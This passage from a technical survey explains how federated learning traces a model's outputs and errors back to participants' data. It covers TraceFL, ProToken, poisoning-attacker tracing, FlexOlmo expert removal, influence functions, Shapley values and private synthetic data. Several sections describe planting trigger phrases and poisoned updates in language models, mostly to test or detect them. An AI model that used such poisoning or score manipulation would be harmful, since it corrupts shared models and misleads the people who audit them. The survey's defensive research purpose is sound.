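2. It computes how strongly each number in a layer's output affects the score of that token. This is the gradient again.
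3. It feeds the saved input through the same layer with one participant's weights in place of the global ones, multiplies each number in the result by its gradient, and adds up the products.
4. It repeats this for each participant and adds the scores over the chosen layers.

When the answer is complete, the tool adds up each participant's scores for all the tokens and applies softmax. In the tests, the whole calculation took one to two seconds per answer.

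Checking the results was the hard part, because a language model has usually learned a great deal from public text before the federation starts, and nobody knows whether a medical answer came from a hospital's data or from that earlier training. Gill and colleagues therefore added a marker phrase, paired with a fixed refusal sentence, to the data of chosen participants. When the model responded to the phrase with that sentence, only those participants could have been the source.

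In the main experiment, two of six participants had the phrase. Gill and colleagues trained four small models, with 270 million to 1 billion weights, on medicine, finance, mathematics and coding. Across the 16 combinations of model and subject, ProToken ranked one of the two sources first in 98.62% of cases on average. In a larger experiment, 25 of 55 participants had the phrase, and accuracy was 92.00% for one model and 95.24% for another.

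This is better evidence than the label test for TraceFL, because the origin of the answer is certain. However, picking either source counted as a success, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time with six participants and about 45% of the time with 55. The main experiment also used only five test answers per configuration, so each error lowered a round's score by 20 percentage points.

When Gill and colleagues used one layer at a time, average accuracy was 66% with the gradients and 36% without them. The lower figure is barely above chance (33%), although they describe it as a meaningful signal. Nearly all of the accuracy above chance therefore seems to come from the gradients.

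ProToken also stresses how clearly its method separates the sources from the other participants, whose scores were close to zero. Some of this separation comes from the arithmetic, because softmax depends on the gap between participants' totals, and that gap grows with the length of the answer. If two participants score 0.6 and 0.4 on a single token, softmax gives them 0.55 and 0.45. If the same gap of 0.2 recurs over 20 tokens, the totals differ by 4, and the final scores are 0.98 and 0.02. A score of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean a 98% chance that the participant was responsible.

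Ordinary answers are likely to be much harder to trace than the planted ones. A strange sentence that only two participants have in their data changes their models in a distinctive way. Advice about treating migraine could come from several hospitals at once, or from none of them if the model had learned it before federated training began. Even then, softmax makes the participants' scores add up to 1, so ProToken cannot indicate that the answer came from somewhere else. According to the thesis, nobody has tried the method with LoRA, a common way to adapt large models.

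### Would the output change without that participant?

Calling a hospital responsible for a diagnosis normally implies that the model would have answered differently without that hospital, but the scores don't measure this. In the example with shares of 3 and 2, suppose the second participant leaves and the first keeps the same model. The averaged weights become (2, 0), and the neuron's value rises from 5 to 6. So the second participant made the predicted label less likely, even though it had a positive score of 0.4 for that label.

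The ranking at a single neuron is still correct if all participants have equal amounts of data, but it may be wrong if the amounts differ. Suppose two hospitals have identical models and hold 100 and 300 examples. TraceFL would give them shares of 1 and 3 in a neuron with the value 4, but removing either hospital would change nothing. ProToken avoids this problem by leaving the amount of data out of its scores.

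A developer with all ten models from a round could check a ranking by leaving one out, averaging the other nine and running the input again. This takes no training and would be a natural test for TraceFL, but it covers only one round. If a hospital had never joined, the others would have received different global models in later rounds and would have trained differently. FedDebug comes closer to testing that case because it stores the participants' models and lets a developer return to an earlier round, drop a suspect and resume training. The other participants would have to train again, though, and some may no longer have the data they used.

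Even a correct ranking of participants would not determine how to reward them, a question the thesis leaves open. Researchers more often approach that question with the Shapley value, which is the value a participant adds, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined.

### Influence from earlier rounds

TraceFL and ProToken score only the participants in the latest round. In TraceFL's largest test, these were ten of 1,000 participants. The other 990 could not be ranked, even if they had helped train the model the ten started from. For example, a hospital with mislabelled scans might take part in round 5 but not in round 40. If its error is still in the global model, every participant in round 40 starts with that error, and TraceFL will divide the blame among them.

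A developer can include earlier rounds by keeping the old updates. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, did this to find participants who had deliberately taught a model to misread certain inputs. During training, their server saves the global model and the individual updates from selected rounds. After someone discovers a suspicious error, it calculates how far each participant's updates pushed the model towards that error:

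$$s_i=-\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot g_t^{(i)}$$

Here $x$ is the misread input, $y$ is the wrong label, and $\ell$ is the loss for that label, which falls as the model becomes more likely to output it. $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the weight change that participant $i$ sent back, and $\alpha_t$ is the server's step size. Suppose the model has a single weight and the step size is 1. In round 5, the slope of the loss is 2 and the participant changes the weight by −0.3, which adds 0.6 to the participant's score. In round 12, the slope is 1 and the change is +0.1, which subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.5, so the participant pushed the model towards the error overall. The formula makes the same straight-line approximation as an influence function, but it requires the participants' updates instead of their examples.

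Jia and colleagues noticed that some honest participants also get high scores. If the wrong label is "fat", a hospital with thousands of correctly labelled images of fat also pushes the model towards that label. A high score may therefore show only that a participant has many examples of the label, which is all that TraceFL's test on correct predictions required.

To separate the two groups, Jia and colleagues compute another score for a random input with the same label. The honest hospital pushes the model towards "fat" for both inputs, while an attacker does so mainly for the input it wants the model to misread. Jia and colleagues report that this comparison traced attackers accurately on five datasets, including attackers who adapted to the method.

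Keeping the updates requires storage space and reduces privacy. For the early GPT model in the TraceFL tests, storing ten models per round for 80 rounds would take about 370 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, though saving only some rounds would reduce this. The loss of privacy may be more serious, since updates can reveal what people typed and the server would keep them permanently instead of combining them promptly.

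### If the server sees only the sum

All these methods need each participant's separate model or update. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the updates, so it cannot divide a neuron's value among the participants. It also cannot recover each participant's contribution from the global model, because very different contributions can produce the same average, as in the earlier example of the three hospitals.

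The server could still trace an output to a group. If it collected a separate sum from each of ten groups of phones, TraceFL's arithmetic would apply to the groups unchanged. This would be most useful if each group's members shared something, such as a country or a keyboard language, because the developer would then learn what kind of data was involved. Smaller groups would give more precise answers but offer their members less protection. Gill and colleagues mention a related method, FedGT, which looks for malicious participants by checking overlapping groups, but say it is limited to between 15 and 30 participants.

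In principle, participants could also compute their own shares from their weights and the neuron's inputs and gradient, which the server could send them. But they would have to keep their old models, be online when the server asked and report their results honestly. Twelve hospitals might agree to this, but it would be impractical with millions of phones.

Small amounts of noise interfere with tracing less than a missing update does. Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL with differential privacy on a GPT model that classified text. At the strongest setting they list, the noise cut the model's accuracy to 89%, from more than 97% at milder settings, but TraceFL still ranked a suitable participant first every time. They report the amount of noise but not $\varepsilon$, so the strength of the privacy guarantee is unclear. If each participant added enough noise to hide its contribution from the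 server, tracing would have to fail because it relies on that contribution. The thesis lists other forms of differential privacy and participants who deliberately try to avoid detection as subjects for future work.

### FlexOlmo: a part that can be switched off

Averaging makes responsibility hard to establish because it mixes everyone's contributions in the same weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, keeps the contributions apart. It is a mixture of experts, a kind of language model in which each layer contains several parallel networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token.

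The participants, whom Shi and colleagues call data owners, do not train together in rounds:

1. The developer trains a model on public text and gives each owner a copy.
2. The owner adds a second expert to every layer, which starts as a duplicate of the public one.
3. The owner trains the new expert, and its entry in the router, on private data. The rest of the model stays fixed.
4. The owner sends the trained expert to the developer, who places it beside the experts from the other owners.

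The fixed public model keeps the new experts compatible with one another, even though no owner has seen another's data or expert. When Shi and colleagues left out this part of the training, the average score in a smaller version of the experiment fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

An expert's router entry is a list of numbers. The router multiplies each number by the matching number in the current token's representation, adds the products, and chooses the experts with the highest totals. Suppose the token is (1, 2) and there are three entries: (1, 0) for the public expert, (0, 1) for a news expert and (−1, 0) for a code expert. The totals are 1, 2 and −1, so a router that picks two experts would use the news and public experts. If the developer deletes the news expert and its entry, the same token goes to the public and code experts.

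The developer can therefore ask the model the same question with and without an owner's expert. If the answer changes, the expert caused the change. This requires no retraining, because the owner's data shaped only that expert and its router entry. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news articles, but its results on other tasks hardly changed.

Deleting an expert reportedly guarantees the complete removal of its data, but an optional extra step makes this slightly less certain. Owners can pick out public texts that resemble their private data, and the developer can use these texts to adjust all the router entries together. The choice of texts may leave a faint trace of one owner's data in the entries of the others. Skipping the step would avoid this and lower the average score only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

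The result is harder to interpret when removing an expert doesn't change the answer. If the news expert and the Reddit expert both learned about the same event, removing either one alone might have no effect, although the model would fail if both were removed. With seven owners there are only 128 possible combinations, so a developer could try them all for an important question. The test can trace an answer to an owner's data, such as a newspaper's archive, but not to an individual article in it.

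The full model combined public text with seven specialised collections, including news, code, mathematics and academic papers. Shi and colleagues used available datasets to stand in for private ones, so no real data owners took part. They report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but their main table shows the average score rising from 42.4 to 52.4, or 24%. In the smaller experiment, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, about 10% more than the best earlier method for merging separately trained models. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained on all the same data without restrictions, scored 51.5 but needed about twice as much computing power to train, so keeping the data apart lowered performance a little.

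The design also requires a lot of computation. The public model has 7 billion weights, and the full version of FlexOlmo has 37 billion, of which 20 billion are active for any token. A version with only three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation as an ordinary model to produce an answer. Each owner also trained on 50 billion tokens. At the speed of the public model's training, that would take roughly 1,800 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which is feasible for a large company but not on a phone.

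Smaller experts would reduce the memory needed. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed the six specialised experts available to them into compact add-ons to the public expert, similar to LoRA. This reduced the combined model from 33.27 billion weights to 10.75 billion, while the average score rose slightly, from 45.46 to 47.18. They chose the add-on sizes using results on the same benchmarks, so the higher score is less convincing than the memory saving. The add-ons remain separate, so a developer can still remove them one at a time.

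Keeping the experts separate makes removal possible, but it also exposes each owner more than secure aggregation would, because the developer receives every expert individually. To test how much text someone could recover from the model, Shi and colleagues gave it the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and checked whether it could reproduce what followed. It succeeded for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data alone and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

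The router entries can also reveal information. Each one begins as the average of numerical summaries of an owner's documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that this average describes the private collection, and that a single document can shift it noticeably if the collection is small. FlexOlmo trains the entries further before the owner releases them, so they no longer match the average exactly. To protect the private average, *MetaMoE* mixes it with an average taken from public texts. This works only if nobody knows how many private documents went into the private average, but in ordinary federated averaging the server knows how many examples each participant holds, because it uses that number to weight the participant's update.

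## Can the influence of data held elsewhere be measured?

An influence function needs each training example's gradient and the curvature of the loss over all the data, and a federated server can compute neither on its own. The participants can compute both between them, because the loss that a federation minimises is an average of the participants' own losses, weighted by how many examples each holds. Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, write it in this form. The curvature of an average is the average of the curvatures, so

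$$H=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,H_k$$

where $H_k$ is the curvature of participant $k$'s own loss. For a large model $H_k$ is far too big to send, but nobody has to send it. The influence formula uses the curvature only to find a list of numbers $s$ that satisfies $Hs=\nabla L(z',\theta^*)$, where $z'$ is the query. The server and the participants can find $s$ together:

1. The server computes the query's gradient and makes a first guess at $s$.
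2. It sends the guess to the participants. Each one multiplies its own curvature by the guess, which is possible without writing out the whole of $H_k$, and returns the product.
3. The server averages the products, compares the result with the query's gradient and improves its guess. It repeats the exchange until the two match.
4. The server sends out the final $s$. Each participant multiplies it by the gradient of each of its own examples, and the results are the influence scores.

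Suppose two hospitals train a model with one weight, $\theta$, which predicts a value $y$ from a measurement $x$ as $\theta x$, with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. Hospital A holds the examples (1, 2) and (1, 6), and hospital B holds (2, 5). The best weight is 3. At that weight, the gradients $x(\theta x-y)$ are 1 and −3 for A's examples and 2 for B's. The curvatures $x^2$ are 1, 1 and 4. For any guess $s$, each hospital multiplies $s$ by the sum of its examples' curvatures, so A returns $2s$ and B returns $4s$. The average over the three examples is $2s$.

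For the query (1, 5), the gradient is −2. The server solves $2s=-2$ to get $s=-1$, which gives scores of −1 and 3 for A's examples and −2 for B's. Retraining confirms the signs. Without A's second example, the weight would fall to 2.4 and the prediction would move away from 5. Without B's example, the weight would rise to 4 and the prediction would move toward 5.

Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings (2022), in *A Practical Influence Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Data Filtering in Federated Learning*, call the formula poorly suited to federated learning. They say it would require moving the data in every round, but the procedure above avoids this. Their other objections, that the formula assumes a loss that curves upward everywhere and that the computation is heavy, are harder to answer. Each guess at $s$ has as many numbers as the model has weights, so each repetition requires about as much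 communication as a round of training. The participants also have to stay online and keep their old data, which is again easier for hospitals than for phones.

### What the scores give away

Secure aggregation can protect the curvature products, because the server needs only their sum. It doesn't help with the scores, which always add up to zero at the minimum of the loss, as they do in the example, because the gradients cancel there. The server therefore needs separate scores for each example, or at least for each participant.

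Those scores contain information about the data. The server knows that $s$ is −1, so a score of −1 means a gradient of 1. If the server also knows that $x$ was 1, it can work out that $y$ was 2. In a larger model, one score gives only one equation about a gradient with many unknown entries. But the server chooses the queries, and every new query adds an equation about the same example. Participants could limit what the server learns by answering few queries, adding noise, or reporting only that a high-scoring record exists.

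The developer still could not read that record, so someone at the hospital would have to open it and check whether it was mislabelled.

### Frog: debugging records split between two companies

The most complete system of this kind, Frog, deals with a different arrangement, in which two organisations hold different facts about the same people. *Enabling SQL-based Training Data Debugging for Federated Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a financial company that knows applicants' incomes and a bank that knows their deposits, which together train a model to approve credit cards. An analyst notices that the model rejects half of the applicants who earn more than 200,000, and believes it should reject none. Frog takes this complaint and ranks the training records by how much deleting them would help to resolve it.

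Frog uses the ordinary influence formula but applies it to the rejection rate instead of a single output. The rate jumps when individual decisions flip, so the calculation replaces each yes or no with the model's probability. This is difficult to compute because every training record is split between two owners, and neither can compute a whole gradient.

Their first attempt, FedRain, trained an exact logistic regression (a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability) and did much of the computation on encrypted numbers. Some partial results still had to be sent unencrypted, and each training step gave the company new equations about the bank's data. With 1,000 records and ten features on the bank's side, the company could solve those equations after about ten steps, while training often needs around a thousand.

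Frog changes the model instead. Each side trains a small logistic model on its own features, and the prediction is the sum of the two outputs, each multiplied by a private factor. If the company's part is 0.5, the bank's part is 0.2 and the correct label is 1, the error is −0.3. Both sides need only this error to adjust their own weights. To find the records behind a complaint, they then proceed as follows:

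1. They compute how the rejection rate responds to each weight.
2. Each side computes the curvature for its own weights. The company computes the part that involves both sides, using encrypted numbers from the bank.
3. The bank puts the parts together, solves for $s$ and sends the company the entries that belong to the company's weights.
4. Each side multiplies its entries of $s$ by its half of every record's gradient. They exchange the resulting partial scores and add them.
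5. They delete the top-ranked records, retrain and repeat.

Liu, Wu and colleagues tested Frog on two small medical datasets after changing some positive labels to negative. On 442 diabetes records with 30% of the positive labels changed, debugging raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.73 to 0.82, compared with 0.85 for training on clean data. On 569 breast cancer records with half of the positive labels changed, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.83, compared with 0.87 for clean data. Deleting the records with the highest loss, which needs no influence scores, reached only 0.74 on the diabetes data and 0.64 on the breast cancer data. FedRain, limited to its few training steps, reached 0.64 and 0.17.

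In a third test, the model predicted who earns a high salary, and the complaint was that it should predict this at equal rates for women and men. After Frog deleted records, women's share of the two rates rose from 21% to 49%, and the F1 score hardly changed. This doesn't prove that the deleted records were wrong, because Frog deletes records that conflict with the complaint even if the complaint is mistaken. In the medical tests, the complaint stated the true answer, which a real analyst may not know.

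The privacy guarantee also doesn't prevent the bank from learning the company's labels. Liu, Wu and colleagues count a protocol as secure if infinitely many datasets could have produced the messages, and they prove this for Frog when there are more records than features. But during training, the company sends its part of the prediction minus the label, which is −0.5 in the example. As long as its part lies between 0 and 1, the difference is negative for every label of 1 and positive for every label of 0, so the bank can tell which label each record has.

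Frog works only for two parties and an approximation of logistic regression. Liu, Wu and colleagues expected it to extend to neural networks and more parties, but left both to future work.

### Voting on other participants' data

A developer who only wants to keep bad data out doesn't need an exact influence score. The sign is enough, because it shows whether the data help or harm. Rokvic and colleagues estimate it by letting participants test one another:

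1. A participant trains the current model briefly on a batch of its data, adds noise and sends the last layer to the others. In the experiments this was 0.009% of the model's weights.
2. Each of the others checks whether the change lowers the loss on its own private test data, and votes +1 or −1.
3. Before sending its vote to the server, it sometimes replaces it with a random one.
4. The server adds up the votes for each batch and rejects the batches with low totals.

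At $\varepsilon=1$, each vote arrives with the wrong sign about 38% of the time, so the server learns little from a single vote. But if 99 participants all favour a batch, their noisy votes add up to about 24 on average, and if they all oppose it, to about −24. Chance typically moves the total by about 10 either way, so the server can usually tell the two cases apart.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, 30 of 100 participants had batches in which 90% of the labels were replaced with random ones. With evenly spread data, the vote caught 97% of the bad batches, and 92% of the batches it rejected were bad. With uneven data, it still caught 94%, but only 69% of the rejected batches were bad. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, that figure was 55%, so nearly half of the rejected batches had correct labels. With 500 participants, the 69% figure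 for CIFAR-10 rose to 85%. FedDebug has a similar weakness, since an unusual participant can look like a faulty one.

Influence can also be used to group unusual participants instead of rejecting them. In *Lazy But Effective*, Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings (2025) had each participant measure how much the others' briefly trained models helped on its own data, then train only with the participants whose models helped. They tested this on GPT-2 with text in Norwegian, Swedish and Danish. The method wasn't given the number of groups, but it formed three that roughly matched the languages. The resulting models did nearly as well as one trained on all the text in one place, whereas ordinary federated averaging failed to learn the task. A developer who can't read the text would learn that it falls into three groups, but not that the groups are languages.

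### Can a smaller model do the ranking?

A participant's computers may not be able to handle influence calculations on a large model, but a smaller substitute would need less computation. In a study of limited access, where outsiders had the training data but not the model, Zhang and colleagues measured how much less accurate attribution scores are when they come from a substitute. They retrained the target network on 50 random parts of the data and checked how well the scores had predicted the order of the results, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no predictive value.

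For the image classifier ResNet-9, scores from an identical network reached only 0.32. Substitutes from the same family reached between 0.21 and 0.32, and the lowest came from a network with 1.5% as many weights. Networks of other designs reached 0.05 to 0.14, even when larger than the target. Training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs barely helped. For GPT-2, a substitute two-thirds the size did as well as GPT-2 itself, at about 0.16, and one with 3% of the weights reached 0.10.

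These substitutes had all learned from the complete training data, which no single participant in a federation holds. More promisingly, the public version of GPT-2 scored 0.18 before any training on these texts, slightly higher than after it. If that holds more widely, each hospital could rank its own records using a small public model from the right family, with no extra federated training. The ranking would be rough, but the real model's ranking is also rough.

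### Leaving out a whole participant

The same "what if it were missing" question applies to participants, and here the server may not need anyone's examples. Let $v(S)$ be the accuracy of the model that a group $S$ of participants would train together. The leave-one-out value of participant $i$ is the accuracy lost when it alone is missing:

$$\text{LOO}(i)=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

where $N$ is the full group. The Shapley value instead averages what the participant adds over every order in which the participants could have joined:

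$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

In a hypothetical group of three hospitals, A and B would each reach an accuracy of 60% alone, and C would reach 40%. A and B together would reach 62%, C with either A or B would reach 80%, and all three would reach 82%. With no participants, the value is 0.

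| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 2 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 2 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **27.7** | **27.7** | **26.7** |
| **Leave-one-out value** | **2** | **2** | **20** |

C matters ten times as much as A by leave-one-out, but slightly less than A by the Shapley value. The two measures differ because A and B have nearly the same data. If only A leaves, the model loses just 2 points of accuracy because B's data remains. If both leave, accuracy falls from 82% to 40%, a loss of 42 points that their leave-one-out values of 2 each don't reveal. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which A joins before B and so contributes the information their data shares.

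Leave-one-out therefore measures how much worse the present federation's model would be if one hospital left and the others stayed. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit or money, because its values add up to the full 82 points, two participants that add the same amount to every group get the same value, and one that never adds anything gets zero. The leave-one-out values add up to only 24 points, so using them to divide credit would leave most of the accuracy unassigned.

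Both definitions allow $v$ to be something other than accuracy. If $v(S)$ is the probability that the group's model would label one scan as fat, the same calculation explains that single prediction. It would also measure whether the prediction would change without a given hospital, which TraceFL's shares do not measure.

### The cost of an exact answer

An exact Shapley value requires a separate training run for every possible group of participants. Three hospitals can form seven groups, nine can form 511 and twelve can form 4,095. If one run takes a day, twelve hospitals would need more than eleven years. Leave-one-out needs only one run per participant in addition to the original, but twelve more runs would still be a heavy burden on the hospitals.

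The server can avoid retraining if it has the individual updates. In each round, it combines the updates of every possible group of participants, tests the resulting models and computes Shapley values. It then averages these values over the rounds. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczók and colleagues, 2026) compared this federated Shapley value with the exact one for nine participants on four image datasets and found rank correlations between 0.966 and 0.996. However, with nine participants the server has to test hundreds of models per round, and each additional participant doubles that number.

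Xue and colleagues estimate a hospital's leave-one-out influence without retraining, and their method accounts for earlier rounds. Removing the hospital's update from the current average is simple arithmetic, but without that hospital the others would also have started the round from a different model. To estimate this second effect, the method takes the difference between the models with and without the hospital after the previous round and uses the curvature of the loss to calculate how much of that difference remains after the others train.

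Suppose a model has one weight, which would have been 0.5 higher after the last round without hospital C. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, one training step multiplies this difference by $1-0.1\cdot 2=0.8$, leaving 0.4. If leaving out C's update in this round adds another 0.1, the new difference is 0.5.

Neural networks can also have negative curvature. At a curvature of −2, the multiplier would be 1.2, and an early error would grow about 9,000-fold in 50 rounds. Xue and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and drop part of the carried-over difference. In their hardest test, the estimated and true effects on the loss had a correlation of 0.62. The method needs the participants' separate models, so it cannot be used with secure aggregation.

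### Scores from sums alone

Secure aggregation hides the updates, but in many federations the server still knows who took part in each round. If the model keeps improving less when a certain hospital is in the group, that hospital's data may be poor. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, turned this idea into three rules. The server tests the global model after every round and then changes the participants' scores:

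- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gains a point.
- If a round improves the model less than the next round does, everyone in it loses a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

The first two rules rely on the fact that improvements usually shrink from one training round to the next. When a round improves the model more than the round before, this suggests that the later round had unusually good data or the earlier one had unusually bad data.

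| Round | Participants | Change in accuracy | Scores after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | +10 | All 0 |
| 2 | C, D | −1 | C −1, D −1, others 0 |
| 3 | A, E | +4 | A 1, B 0, C −2, D −2, E 1 |
| 4 | B, C | +5 | A 0, B 1, C −1, D −2, E 0 |

After three rounds, C and D look equally bad. In round 4, C does well with a different partner, which makes D the more likely problem. A and E each lose a point in the same round although they did nothing wrong, so the scores become useful only after many rounds.

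Pejó and colleagues ran 100 rounds with 5, 25 or 100 participants, whose labels ranged from entirely correct to entirely random. In all twelve settings, the scores ordered the participants better than chance, but the ordering got worse as the number of participants grew. The ordering was also less accurate than that of leave-one-out, which uses individual updates. A participant that sent reversed updates scored 23 to 27 points below the honest ones in a group of five, but only 1 to 5 points below them in a group of 100. Participants that sent empty updates were harder to find. When one of 25 participants did this, the average gap was between 0 and 7 points.

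All participants had the same mix of images and differed only in their wrong labels. With uneven data, a hospital that treats rare diseases might lose points only because its patients are missing from the server's test set.

The method also requires that the group taking part changes from round to round and that its members are known. Pejó and colleagues regard what it reveals as a privacy leak. A federation can stop the leak by having everyone join every round or by hiding who took part. Differential privacy that protects whole participants would also stop it, but the noise this needs would make the model much less useful. The method would fail on phones because the server can't follow a phone from one round to the next.

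A server can also choose the groups deliberately. *FedGT* (2023) borrows the idea from medical group testing, in which a laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests them together. The server receives a separate sum of updates from each of several overlapping groups. If the sums for A+B and B+C look bad but the sum for C+D looks fine, B is the likely source of the problem. The overlaps must be chosen carefully, because a server with the sums for A+B, B+C and A+C could calculate all three updates exactly.

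If everyone joins every round, the participants can supply what the server lacks. Each one knows its own update, so it can add that update to the round's starting model, subtract it from the finished one, and test both resulting models. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues combine the two tests. For hospital A in the example, joining an empty federation adds 60 points and leaving the full one removes 2, for an average of 31. B also gets 31 and C gets 30. Scaled to add up to 82, the scores are 27.6, 27.6 and 26.7, almost the same as the Shapley values.

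Here each hospital reports its own result and could lie. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues therefore offer a second score, which calculates a participant's value only from the others' reports. In the example it gives 27.4, 27.4 and 27.2. But this score gives some credit even to a participant that contributes nothing, a quarter of the total in one of their three-participant examples. Participants can also still lower one another's scores by misreporting.

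In the experiments with nine participants, both new scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.98 with the exact Shapley value, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. The server never saw an individual update, but it needed a balanced test set that it could share with every participant. A federation formed because its members aren't allowed to share data might not have such a set.

### How stable are the scores?

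A participant's score can change even when no one's data has changed. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejó, Biczók and colleagues, 2025) found that the server's choice of method for combining updates can substantially alter the scores. A hospital's payment could therefore depend on a technical setting unrelated to its patients. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) made the scores more consistent by collecting additional samples of each participant's contribution.

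Consistent scores can still be wrong if a participant manipulates them. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that a single participant could raise its rank from last of ten to as high as second, with little or no loss in the model's accuracy.

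## Can synthetic examples stand in for data nobody may read?

A score can point to a suspicious hospital or record, but someone still has to look at the data to learn what is wrong. Augenstein and colleagues proposed that the participants jointly train a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, and that the developer read those examples instead of the real data. The developer never needs any participant's individual update, so this approach works even when only noised results leave the system.

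A generator trained on all the data would mostly produce ordinary examples, and the developer is usually looking for something out of the ordinary. The method therefore starts from the question a developer would ask before opening any files:

1. The developer decides which examples would be worth reading, such as images that the model misread or words missing from its vocabulary.
2. The developer writes this choice as a filter, a small program that runs on the devices. It can pick out whole devices, single examples or both.
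3. The devices train a generator only on the examples that pass the filter, with the usual clipping and noise.
4. The developer reads samples from the generator, often next to samples from a second generator that learned from healthy data.

Finding bias takes an extra step, in which a generator trained on the public dataset rates how likely each private example is. A filter keeps only the unlikely examples, and a second generator trained on them produces samples that show what the public data lack. Augenstein and colleagues suggested this method but tested only simpler filters.

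### A keyboard bug that shows up in invented words

Their first experiment used posts by 342,477 members of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, in place of private messages. They joined the first two words in 10% of the sentences, so that "i have" reached the keyboard model as a single word. The joined words were missing from the model's 10,000-word vocabulary, so they counted as unknown. A developer would have noticed more unknown words than usual, but could not have looked at them.

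Two generators pointed to the cause. One was the keyboard model, which can write sentences by repeatedly predicting the next word. After the bug, its sentences began with an unknown word more often. The other, trained only on the unknown words, spelled out words letter by letter. Before the bug, it mostly produced programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". Afterwards, its top outputs were "i have" and "i am". A space inside a word suggests that the program that splits sentences into words is at fault.

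| Sentences with the bug | Unknown words in the training text | Joined words among the 20 most likely | Most likely generated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% | 0 | regex |
| 1% | 6.63% | 0 | regex |
| 10% | 7.60% | 9 | i have |
| 100% | 17.89% | 20 | i have |

When the bug affected 1% of sentences, the list looked normal, perhaps because the bug was too rare to show up there even without privacy noise. With the bug in 10% of sentences, "i have" made up about 8 in every 1,000 generated words. With a tenth as many bugs, it would make up about 0.9 in 1,000, below the twentieth word on the list, at 1.55. A developer might still have found it by reading further down or searching for words with a space in them, but that requires some idea of what to look for.

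Each model trained for 2,000 rounds with 5,000 people per round, which gave an $\varepsilon$ of 9.22 for that model alone. The developer reads examples from two models trained on the same people's data, and also needs versions from before the bug for comparison. Augenstein and colleagues point out that a full guarantee must count the privacy loss from all these models. Adding the values for two models gives 18.44, though a more careful calculation would give less. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of private synthetic data, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call an $\varepsilon$ of up to 10 reasonable and regard the guarantee above 10 as vacuous on its own.

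### Inverted handwriting

For the second experiment, Augenstein and colleagues imagined a banking app that reads the handwriting on cheques. A faulty update swaps light and dark in the images on half of the phones, and the app starts misreading characters. To simulate this, they used handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 people.

They generated images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Only the discriminator has to learn from real images, so the work can be split between phones and server:

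1. The server sends both networks to the selected phones.
2. Each phone generates some fake images and trains the discriminator to tell them from its own real ones. It returns only the clipped change to the discriminator.
3. The server averages these changes, adds noise and updates the discriminator.
4. The server trains the generator to make images that the new discriminator rates as real. This step needs random numbers and the discriminator, but nobody's images.

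The generator gets the same privacy guarantee as the discriminator. Let $A(D)$ be the discriminator trained on the data $D$, and let $g$ be the procedure that turns it into a generator. For any set $S$ of possible generators, write $g^{-1}(S)$ for the discriminators that lead to a generator in $S$. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of discriminators, including this one, so

$$P(g(A(D))\in S)=P(A(D)\in g^{-1}(S))\le e^{\varepsilon}P(A(D')\in g^{-1}(S))+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}P(g(A(D'))\in S)+\delta$$

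The same argument, known as post-processing, applies to the images. Once the generator is trained, the developer can sample and view any number of them without further loss of privacy.

The filter sorted phones by how accurately the app read their owners' writing. Before the bug, accuracy was above 93.9% on a quarter of the phones and below 88.2% on another quarter. With the bug, only 425 phones were above 93.9%, while 2,125 were below 88.2%. Augenstein and colleagues trained one GAN on each group. The generated characters were crude, but comparing the two sets made the inversion obvious. After removing the bug, they retrained both GANs and the inverted images disappeared. Sorting individual images by whether the app had read them correctly also worked.

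The group sizes suggest that the filter helped a good deal. They are what one would expect if all 1,700 affected phones landed in the low-accuracy group along with 425 healthy ones, so that 80% of the group had the bug, compared with 50% of all phones. If the bug had affected only 1% of phones, the same filter would have put 34 affected phones and about 840 healthy ones in the low-accuracy group. Only 4% of the group would then have had the bug, and a generator could easily have missed it.

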